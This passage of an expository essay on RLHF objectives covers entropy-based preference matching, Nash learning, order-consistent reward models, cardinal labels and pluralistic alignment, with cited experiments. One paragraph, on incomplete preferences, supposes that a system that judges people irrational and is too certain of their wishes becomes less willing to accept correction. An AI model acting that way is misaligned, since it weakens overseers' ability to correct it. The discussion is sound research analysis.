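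To test whether references are so lopsided, they drew two answers to each of many questions and compared the reference's probabilities for them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's predicted votes on the same pairs were much more even.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the probability of a particular string is a poor guide to how often a policy expresses that string's meaning. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length differences cause much of the imbalance. As in the earlier example of long and short sentences, a policy can give long answers most of the time even if each one is far less probable than any short answer.

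### Preference matching

To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy matches the raters if it gives each answer with probability $\pi^*(y) = e^{r(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all answers. To reach this distribution, training maximises the average of $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$. The bonus is the average of $-\log \pi(y)$, which is the policy's entropy. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and highest if it gives all answers equally often.

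| Policy | Average score | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.51 |
| Equal thirds | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |
| 60/30/10 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The raters' distribution has the highest total, and this holds for any set of scores. Since $r(y) = \log \pi^*(y) + \log Z$, the objective equals

$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

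Xiao and colleagues also prove that no essentially different bonus would work. Suppose the bonus for an answer is some function $R$ of its probability. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$, which is what a little more probability on an answer is worth, must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability between answers. For the optimum to be the matching policy, $r$ must equal $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Combining the two gives

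$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

and integrating gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The constants don't matter. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does $C_2/\pi$, because averaging it over the policy multiplies it by $\pi$ and leaves $C_2$ for each answer.

The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1, which Xiao and colleagues present as an advantage because the developer has nothing to tune. But that weight is correct only if raters follow Luce's rule with $\gamma = 1$. If they choose in proportion to $p^\gamma$, the weight must be $\gamma$ to recover $p$. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer.

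When they trained language models this way, the models wrote badly. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average. For OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, it rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 5.5 to 7.2. This is the gibberish problem described earlier, which the reference policy had been preventing.

Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back for improbable text. Their conditional version applies the entropy bonus to an answer only if its reference probability is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and applies the KL penalty otherwise. They prove that the answers that meet the threshold keep the right proportions to one another. But at $\alpha = 0.3$, a question can have at most three such answers, and a long answer is hardly ever one of them. If a developer applies the threshold to single tokens instead,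 the proportions are right only among answers in which every token meets it.

Their measure of success, the preference matching divergence, compares the policy's relative probabilities for two answers to a question with the reward model's predicted votes for them. A divergence of zero means a perfect match.

| Model | $\beta$ | KL penalty | Conditional matching, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
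| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The headline results are the falls from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68, or 29% and 41%. (The rows for different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable, because these experiments also divide the reward by $\beta$, which changes the target.)

The improvement is consistent, but the policies remained far from matching the reward model's predicted vote shares. A policy that always preferred an answer predicted to get 21% of the votes would have a divergence of 1.57. The conditional method also didn't make the outputs more varied. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, entropy fell from 1.05 under the KL penalty to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. These are early results on small models, and the method's designers say it needs testing on much larger ones.

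### Entropy without a reference

A later test of a related objective was discouraging. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They then had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

At the learning rate that suited the KL penalty, all three models over-optimised, raising the reward model's score at the expense of quality. Lower learning rates stabilised the smallest and largest models. The smallest then improved on its starting point, but it did just as well without the entropy bonus. The middle-sized model, with 2.8 billion parameters, over-optimised at every rate Çağatan and Akgün tried and never beat its starting point, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. Entropy rose in the over-optimised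 runs and fell in the stable ones, so adding more of it was unlikely to help. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that the middle-sized model's odd result could be chance.

This experiment isn't a direct test of preference matching. Its objective divides the entropy term by the length of the answer so that the policy can't get a larger bonus by writing more, but the optimum of that objective no longer matches the raters' distribution. The experiment also measured how often a summary wins, which is weak evidence of whether the policy gives different summaries in the right proportions. But the results do suggest that the reference policy, besides pulling the policy away from the raters' distribution, keeps it among texts that the reward model can judge.

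### A target language model instead of a reward

*Beyond RLHF* keeps both terms. It starts from a target language model $\pi^*$, the one the developer would ideally have, without assuming a reward. It assumes that raters choose between two answers in proportion to $\pi^*(y)^\gamma$, the rule described earlier, whose exponent is unidentified.

In the framework, this creates a dilemma for ordinary training. As votes accumulate, a developer should rely more on them and less on the reference, so $\beta$ should shrink. But as $\beta$ shrinks, the policy collapses onto a single answer. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the reference continues to influence the policy however many votes there are.

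The correction is to maximise the reward plus $\gamma$ times the entropy, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. Under the assumed rule the reward is $\gamma \log \pi^*$ plus a constant, and the same reasoning as for the KL penalty gives the optimum

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi^*(y)^{\gamma/(\gamma+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\gamma+\beta)}$$

This has the same form as Dumoulin and colleagues' variant of DPO. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy now approaches the target. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the 20/20/60 reference, the policy produces A 57% of the time, B 30% and C 12%. Under the ordinary objective, it produces A 99.9% of the time.

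*Beyond RLHF* derives two other methods from the same assumption. One fits the language model to the votes directly, as DPO does, but with an explicit KL penalty. The other trains the language model to imply the same choice probabilities as a reward model. For all three methods, the paper proves that the expected KL divergence between the target and the trained policy is at most a constant divided by the number of votes.

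The proofs set $\beta$ to zero and assume that the target is among the policies training could reach, that rewards are bounded, and that the answers people compared adequately cover the answers the target would give. Part of the bound grows as $1/\gamma^2$, because votes carry little information about the target when $\gamma$ is small. If a developer assumes the wrong $\gamma$, training will converge just as quickly to the wrong distribution.

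The upper bound on error is tighter for the corrected objective than for the method that resembles DPO, because only the reward model has to learn from the compared pairs, and a reward model may be simpler than a language model. *Beyond RLHF* presents this as theoretical support for the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO. The result is suggestive, but a tighter bound doesn't prove that the actual error is lower.

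In a small simulation with ten possible contexts and ten possible tokens, the error of ordinary RLHF levelled off as votes accumulated, even with the best $\beta$ for each number of votes, and the error of the corrected objective kept falling towards zero. The tests with real language models used the same summarisation task and two of the same Pythia models as Çağatan and Akgün. GPT-4 judged how often each method's summaries beat those written by people:

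| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Corrected objective | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Direct fit with a KL penalty | 49.1% | 59.0% |

The gains from the entropy correction are about one and two percentage points, with standard deviations of around one point over three runs. In a general chat test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the direct fit had a length-adjusted win rate of 53% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, compared with 45% for DPO. It was level with DPO on another benchmark and slightly ahead on a third.

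So entropy seems harmless when the KL penalty stays in place, which fits Çağatan and Akgün's result. But win rates don't measure whether the trained policy gives answers in the target's proportions. A system that always gave the best available answer would do very well on all of these benchmarks, even though it is degenerate under the framework. Only the small simulation tests the framework's main claim.

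### Nash learning from human feedback

Another alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023), does not use scores. It trains a model to predict the votes for any pair of answers, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy gives an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers that answer to the other. The solution is the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent.

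The method needs no scores, so it can handle majorities that form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, any policy that always gave the same answer would lose two-thirds of the votes to some opponent. The method's solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

The variety comes from solving the game, however, and the proportions needn't resemble the raters' preferences. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 80% choose C over A. The policy that solves the game gives A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%. It gives A twice as often as C, even though A wins only 40% of its votes on average, while B and C each win 55%.

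Without a cycle, the variety usually disappears. If one answer beats every other in majority votes, the solution is to give that answer every time, even if each majority is only 51%. In the original three-answer example, Nash learning always gives A, as plain maximisation does.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff would help, allowing any function $\Psi$ of the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. With $\Psi(t) = \log(t/(1-t))$ and votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. They find that when one answer beats every other, it is always the solution, as long as $\Psi$ gives every winning majority at least the payoff of a tie and every losing minority less. The exact payoffs don't otherwise matter, so a preference model that predicts the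 winner of each pair but gets the margins badly wrong would still lead to that answer.

That helps a developer who wants the ordering, but it is a problem for one who wants the distribution. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff of this kind can guarantee a unique solution that matches a target policy, even when the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the votes, so it does not apply to preference matching, whose entropy bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities.

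### Loss of variety after training

If these optima describe real training, language models should become less varied as developers train them on preferences. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF substantially reduced the variety of a model's language, even with a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues point to a study of opinion questions in which models often assigned more than 99% probability to the dominant view.

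A fall in variety could come from a small $\beta$, from raters' taste for typical text, or from training that never reaches the optimum. Some of the lost variety may also have been bad answers, and losing those does no harm. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing a trained policy with the optimum that its reward model, reference and $\beta$ imply. If the policy were much less varied than that optimum, the objective couldn't be the whole explanation.

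Training on mathematics and other reasoning problems gives some evidence that it isn't. The reward in such training often comes from checking the answer, so raters' habits don't affect it, and two correct solutions can earn the same reward. Exact maximisation would not favour either one. Yet the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that entropy fell rapidly in early experiments of this kind, and that test results were better with a stronger entropy term. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the fall to random variation that accumulates over a long run and degrades the distribution that training aims at. Other researchers attribute it to the way a popular training algorithm limits each update, or to the architecture of the models.

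Lost variety matters when a system can show a user several answers. Suppose 51% of users like A best, 49% like B best, and the system shows each user four answers. If it always shows A, 49% of users never see their favourite. If it picks A or B at random with equal probability each time, each user has a 94% chance of seeing their favourite.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They want a policy that does well when the system draws $k$ answers and the user takes the best one. They use a game in which $k+1$ players each give one answer and the user's favourite wins. If everyone plays the same equilibrium policy, each player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and a player who switches to another policy can't do better. The other $k$ answers therefore contain the winner with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, whatever policy that player uses.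 With four answers, the guarantee is 80%, and Cai and Zheng show that no method can guarantee more in general. They also construct cases in which the policy that Nash learning produces keeps giving the same answer, so drawing more answers raises the guarantee barely above 50%.

Variety also matters if the developer's aims might change. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses RLHF as a reweighting of the answers a model would otherwise give, and concludes that it improves quality when the objective is stable and correct but reduces flexibility when the objective is uncertain or users want different things. In the example with the 20/20/60 reference, the original model gives C 60% of the time. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, it would give C about once in 20 million answers, so a developer who later found that some users needed C could not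 recover it by drawing a few more samples.

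## The argument for recovering an ordering

Developers who want a system to give A every time, however the votes split, can defend that choice with four premises:

1. A person has one ordering over the possible answers.
2. Choices that depart from the ordering are errors.
3. The trained system should find the best answer.
4. Any reward that ranks the answers correctly is good enough for finding it.

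If all of these are true, the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three-answer example matter only as evidence that A comes first. Recovering an ordering also places few demands on the data, because a developer who gets the noise slightly wrong will usually misjudge the gaps between answers but still get their order right.

### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the argument its strongest technical form. They propose that a reward model needs only order consistency. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned one. The learned reward is order-consistent if, for any two answers $a$ and $b$ with different true rewards,

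$$\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big)\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive only if both differences have the same sign, so the learned reward $\hat r$ always scores the better answer higher and is a strictly increasing function of $r$. Doubling or exponentiating every reward would change the gaps between rewards but not which answer is best.

Nobody observes $r$ directly. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators choose the better answer with a probability of at least one half, and that this probability rises with the true gap between the answers. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy the assumption, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. But under this assumption, departures from the ordering already count as errors, since it rules out a majority that systematically favours the worse answer. The skewed noise and the strong defaults in earlier examples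 violate it.

Under this assumption, a developer can improve the ranking by predicting more votes correctly. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on every pair. A reward model that ranks a share $q$ of the pairs correctly agrees with a share $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$ of new votes. Agreement is highest, at 70%, when every pair is in the right order, and a model that agrees with 68% of votes has 95% of the pairs right.

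The formal bound that Sun and colleagues prove is much less useful. It assumes that the learned ranking agrees with at least $1 - \delta\varepsilon$ of the votes, where $\varepsilon$ is below 0.15, and that annotators are right with probability at least $\sqrt{1 - 3\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. The ranking is then correct for at least $1 - 4\varepsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of pairs. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0$, the ranking has to agree with at least 99.5% of votes and annotators have to be at least 97.3% accurate on every pair, yet the bound guarantees a correct ranking for only 70% of pairs.

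A simpler count gives a stronger bound. The ranking can be wrong about a pair only if the vote is wrong or the ranking disagrees with the vote. The vote is wrong at most 2.7% of the time and the ranking disagrees with it at most 0.5% of the time, so the ranking is right at least 96.8% of the time. Neither bound applies to ordinary annotators, because no model can agree with 99.5% of new votes if a third of those votes are mistakes.

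### A classifier instead of Bradley-Terry

If only the ranking matters, reward learning does not need the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, a winner and a loser, and train a classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Any standard classifier will work, including one built from decision trees.

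In the three-answer example, if all pairs are equally common, A wins 76% of its comparisons, B 54% and C 20%. The classifier's scores are therefore 1.16, 0.17 and −1.41. The ranking is correct, but A leads B by 1.00 instead of 0.69, and B leads C by 1.58 instead of 1.10. Best-of-n would pick the same answers with either set of scores, but a policy trained with a KL penalty would behave differently. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability, it would give A 69% of the time instead of 60%.

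An answer's average win rate is also its Borda count, so the classifier's ranking can depend on which others people compare each answer with. Under Bradley-Terry, the mix of other answers doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is the same for every answer, because a better answer then always has a higher average win rate.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), a fine-tuned version of each, and questions from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They simulated the annotators' votes with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards. The simulated votes were wrong 5% to 38% of the time, depending on the run. They then used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers and scored the pick with the existing reward model.

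| Condition | What worked better |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of labels wrong | Bradley-Terry |
| More labels wrong | The classifier, which lost less as errors increased |
| 5,000 to 40,000 labels, at one fixed noise setting | The classifier |
| Two similar answers to each question | Comparing answers to different questions |
| The best and worst of ten answers to each question | Little need to compare across questions |

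The classifier's success is surprising because the simulated votes followed Bradley-Terry exactly. With limited and noisy data, a learner that used the correct choice rule did worse than one that didn't. But the simulation was built with one true ordering, and every departure from it was an error by design. Picking the best of 500 also uses only the ranking. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how to recover an ordering if people have one.

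The results on comparing answers to different questions need more caution. Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and answers to different questions tend to be further apart. In these experiments, two random answers to the same question were about as close as the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, so close comparisons are probably common when annotators only compare answers to the same question. A simulated annotator can easily compare answers to different questions because it has a score for every answer, but a person may have no basis for saying whether a sonnet is better than a tax calculation.

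### Where the ranking isn't enough

Two reward functions can rank three outcomes in the same order but rank a gamble between them differently. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the gamble is still worth 1.5, but it is now worse than the middle outcome.

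The sizes of the differences in reward matter when a system must act without knowing what will happen, as when a coding agent decides whether to apply a patch that will either fix a program or break it. If the reward applies to outcomes, training averages the rewards of the possible outcomes, and that average depends on how far apart the rewards are. A chatbot that picks the best of several finished answers to one question needs only their order.

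With a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the policy even when nothing is uncertain, which is why the classifier's scores led to a different policy from Bradley-Terry's.

A system also needs more than a ranking to decide whether its best answer is good enough to give. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to Bradley-Terry scores, which are only relative and so provide no obvious threshold for acceptance. It instead trains a reward model to predict a distribution over quality ratings, with the help of labels such as "good" and "bad".

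The most common difficulty is that one network has to answer every question. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that an algorithm given only which answer is better cannot always select the best model training could reach. Suppose training can reach either model A, which corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, or model B, which improves the spelling and style of two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, A is better. If all three are worth 1, B is better. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must choose the same model and be wrong in one of them.

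Even comparisons across questions could show only that the medical correction is the largest improvement, not how many small improvements would outweigh it.

The theorem assumes votes without noise. With noisy votes, a defender could use Bradley-Terry to infer the gaps from the size of the majorities. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious typo over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The two majorities are about the same size, although avoiding dangerous advice matters far more than avoiding a typo. They add that most pairs in real datasets get only one vote, but this is a weaker point because a reward model can learn from similar pairs.

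They also tracked 100 comparisons while training a language model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training evidently does fit some answers less well in order to fit others better, and the data contain no information about which answers are worth fitting less well.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, all with hypothetical payments. Annotators estimated that making them took 6–10% longer than ordinary voting. Replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures was worth 6.34 on the study's scale, and replacing a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

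A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on the kind of label used in the test. Bradley-Terry requires the noise within each pair to be logistic but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair, so it isn't undermined by Whitfill and Slocum's objection that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. Their better evidence is that language models trained on the amounts scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

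A rich annotator may offer more money than a poor one for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it also hides how much more some people care than others about the answers as a whole.

Developers could instead ask annotators whether one answer is slightly better or much better than the other. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn from the data how large the reward gap must be for each label, whereas Llama 2's developers had set margins by hand. Their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

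Labels like these could show whether the gamble is better than the middle outcome. It is better exactly when the step from middle to best is larger than the step from worst to middle. The gamble is therefore better with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, where the steps are 1 and then 2, but not with rewards of 0, 2 and 3, where they are 2 and then 1. If an annotator calls the first step slight and the second large, we can infer that the gamble is better, provided that the words mean the same thing for both pairs and that strength of feeling is a good guide to which risks are worth taking.

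### The inner rational agent

Economists make a similar claim that people have one ordering and sometimes fail to follow it. In a well-known experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of \$7.12, even though both groups could go home with the same things. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly.

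Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes people have an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, which human psychology only interferes with. Reward learning makes much the same assumption when it models a choice as a fixed utility plus noise.

One objection is that nobody has explained how the inner agent would work. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. A defender might identify the agent with slow, deliberate thinking, but Infante and colleagues point out that deliberate thinking evolved after faster processes and may mainly assist them. We have no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete ordering by itself.

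Finding an inconsistency also doesn't tell us how to correct it. The mug experiment doesn't show whether \$3.12 is too low or \$7.12 is too high. In a second experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't make the apple the right choice.

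Infante and colleagues develop this objection with a character called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but reasoning may not tell him how to weigh enjoyment against health. If it doesn't, he can follow Joe's inclination to pick whichever is displayed more prominently without making a mistake.

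They accept that some choices are mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. An annotator who prefers an answer with an arithmetic error has probably made one too. An annotator who prefers a warm answer on Monday and a brief one on Tuesday is more like Joe.

### An ordering reached on reflection

Defenders of purified preferences reply that the ordering doesn't have to exist in anyone's head. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can explain what purified preferences are without assuming an inner agent. On this view, a departure from the ordering is an error by a standard the person would accept, whatever caused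 the departure.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise preference-based methods in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but suggest something similar. They would infer people's preferences from how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This seems to conflict with the response-time methods described earlier, which treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. Both could be right, since a slow choice might be better considered even if the preference behind it is weak.

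This reply answers the objection about psychology. The statistician Leonard Savage provided a good example of how reflection could work. He preferred a certain \$500,000 (gamble 1) to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$2.5 million, an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2). But he preferred a 10% chance of \$2.5 million (gamble 4) to an 11% chance of \$500,000 (gamble 3). His own theory of rational choice forbids this combination. To see whether the theory was right, he rewrote the gambles as prizes for 100 lottery tickets, here in units of \$100,000:

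| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 12–100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only on the first 11 tickets, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On those tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage concluded that the other tickets were irrelevant and kept his theory.

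So a person can look back at a choice and sincerely call it a mistake. But Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original preferences, and he thought deduction would usually be little help in such cases. He could use the theory to see that two preferences conflicted, but not to decide which one to give up. Infante and colleagues think this kind of reflection constructs a preference that wasn't there before. If so, an annotator's first votes can't be noisy evidence of the preference they would reach on reflection, because that preference doesn't exist yet.

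### Incomplete preferences

Reflection may also end without a ranking. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends a form of purification, accepts that sound reasoning need not produce a complete set of preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within*, their reply to him, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither country to the other without regarding them as equally good. They cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what people want.

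We can tell a gap in the ordering from a tie by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose annotators split evenly between A, a thorough answer, and B, a kind one. Let A+ be A with a typo corrected, and suppose annotators choose A+ over A 95% of the time. If A and B are tied, A+ should also beat B, and Bradley-Terry predicts that it will get 95% of the votes. If there is a gap because annotators can't rank thoroughness against kindness, correcting the typo makes no difference and the split stays at 50–50. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes in this second case would put B between A+ and A, 0.66 log-odds units from each, and so rank B above A even though nobody has that preference.

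In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from them, because they may choose at random and later reverse their choice. In the model they use, the system can act, do nothing or let the person decide. Earlier work on this model found that a system has less reason to let the person decide if it believes the person is irrational and is itself too certain of what they want. If a system mistakes incomplete preferences for irrationality, it could therefore become less likely to accept correction.

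A defender can drop the assumption that preferences are complete and still keep much of the argument. The system would then only need to avoid giving an answer when the person would prefer another one, rather than find the best answer. Any complete ranking that respects the person's existing preferences is enough for this, because any answer they preferred to the top one would have to rank above it. In the example, the fitted ranking puts A+ first, which meets this requirement.

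This works because the annotators' choices between thoroughness and kindness were fair coin tosses. It can fail if they choose as Joe does. Suppose A+ corrects an error in A but has an unfamiliar layout, and annotators can't rank either one against two other answers. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time. Against the other two answers, they go by familiarity, so they choose A 90% of the time and A+ only 10%. On average, A+ then wins 38% of its comparisons and A wins 62%, so the reward model ranks A higher. If the annotators had been free to skip the pairs they couldn't rank, the only votes involving A or A+ would have come from comparing the two with each other, and 95% of those votes favor A+.

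## The argument for recovering a sampling process

A ranking puts A above B whether the vote was 51–49 or 99–1. Developers who think that difference matters can argue for matching the distribution behind the votes:

1. How often people choose each option carries information that a ranking discards.
2. These frequencies reflect a distribution that a person or a population really has.
3. A good system should give its answers in the same proportions.

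The point about information is correct, but it only shows that a system should learn the frequencies. The claim that there is a distribution to recover is most certain for populations. If 60% of people firmly prefer A, that is a fact about the population, however each person decides. The claim is less certain for one person, because some of their inconsistency may be error. Pairwise votes determine the distribution only if the developer assumes an exponent for the choice rule and decides which answers count as duplicates. Most of the disagreement is about whether a system should give answers in proportion to their frequencies.

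### What people produce, pick and want

Three different distributions could be the one to match:

| Distribution | What it measures | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | How often people would come up with an answer themselves | Ask a question without offering any answers |
| Picked | How often they choose it when somebody offers it | Collect votes |
| Wanted | How often they would like the system to give it | Ask about patterns of answers, not single answers |

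A person asked to make up a joke about coffee might nearly always produce the same old pun. If they were shown that pun and a cleverer joke, they might pick the cleverer one 80% of the time. But they wouldn't want to hear that joke in 80% of replies, because it is less funny the second time.

Some research on variety in language models studies the distribution of answers produced. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models with US undergraduates who, around 2004, named the first member of a category that came to mind. Across 14 categories, the most common answer made up 34% of the students' responses. When each model's most frequent answer was counted once, the most common answer made up 75%. The models were less varied than the students, but the students were reporting what came to mind, not recommending it. A novelist who asks for a character's occupation, for example, may want one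 that few people would think of.

Votes measure the distribution of answers people pick, and inferring the distribution they want takes a further assumption. *Beyond RLHF* explicitly assumes that people choose between answers according to an ideal language model's probabilities. Its stated intuition is that the ideal model must give the preferred answer a higher probability, but this supports only an ordering of the probabilities. If people prefer A to B and B to C, an ideal model could produce A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, or 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Dumoulin and colleagues say that fitting a language model directly to the votes is right if one believes that the raters' implicit preference distribution is the ideal model.

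### A sum, a playlist and a contested question

Suppose a bookkeeper picks the right total for a column of figures 90% of the time. A system that matched this rate would get a set of 20 sums entirely right only 12% of the time. The bookkeeper does not want this, because the 90% measures how reliable they are, and they would withdraw their wrong choices if somebody pointed out the mistakes.

A music listener who picks jazz 60% of the time and folk 40% probably doesn't regard the folk as a mistake. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) argues that someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films can reasonably expect recommendations in about the same proportions. Systems trained for accuracy tend to crowd out a person's lesser interests.

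This is a good case for proportions, but a weaker one for sampling. If a system drew each of ten songs independently, with a 60% chance of jazz, it would play exactly six jazz songs only 25% of the time. It could instead plan the list. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, describe a method that adds items to the list one at a time, scoring each candidate by

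$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{relevance} + \lambda \times \text{calibration}$$

where calibration measures how well the list reflects the user's interests, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Proportions here supplement a ranking by relevance and don't replace it.

The listener's 60% could also have a cause the system doesn't observe. Perhaps they always want jazz in the evening and folk in the morning, and do 60% of their listening in the evening. As with probability matching, a system that played jazz at random 60% of the time would then suit them less often than one that always played jazz. A system that checked the clock would suit them every time. Matching the proportions makes sense if the listener wants variety for its own sake, as some of the students who deliberately varied their lottery choices seemed to.

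On a contested public question, a 60–40 split usually reflects disagreement, and neither side regards its own view as a mistake. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, a system could give each view to the corresponding share of users. It could also describe all three views in every answer, or argue from a priority the user has stated, such as access for people with limited mobility.

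Matching the shares serves individual users badly here. Two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite recommendations, and neither would learn that the city is divided. People who want both sides of a 60–40 dispute represented probably want them in the same answer, perhaps with the level of support for each.

Developers could learn more about what people want by having them compare whole patterns, such as ten jazz songs against six jazz and four folk. The bookkeeper would choose the pattern with no wrong totals, and the listener might well choose the mixed playlist. Ordinary preference data can't show which pattern people prefer, because each vote concerns a single answer.

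### Distributional pluralism

The most developed case for matching proportions comes from research on pluralism, which treats disagreement between people as something to represent, not average away. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims that correspond to the three ways of handling the car-free streets:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
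- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective that somebody asks it to take.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

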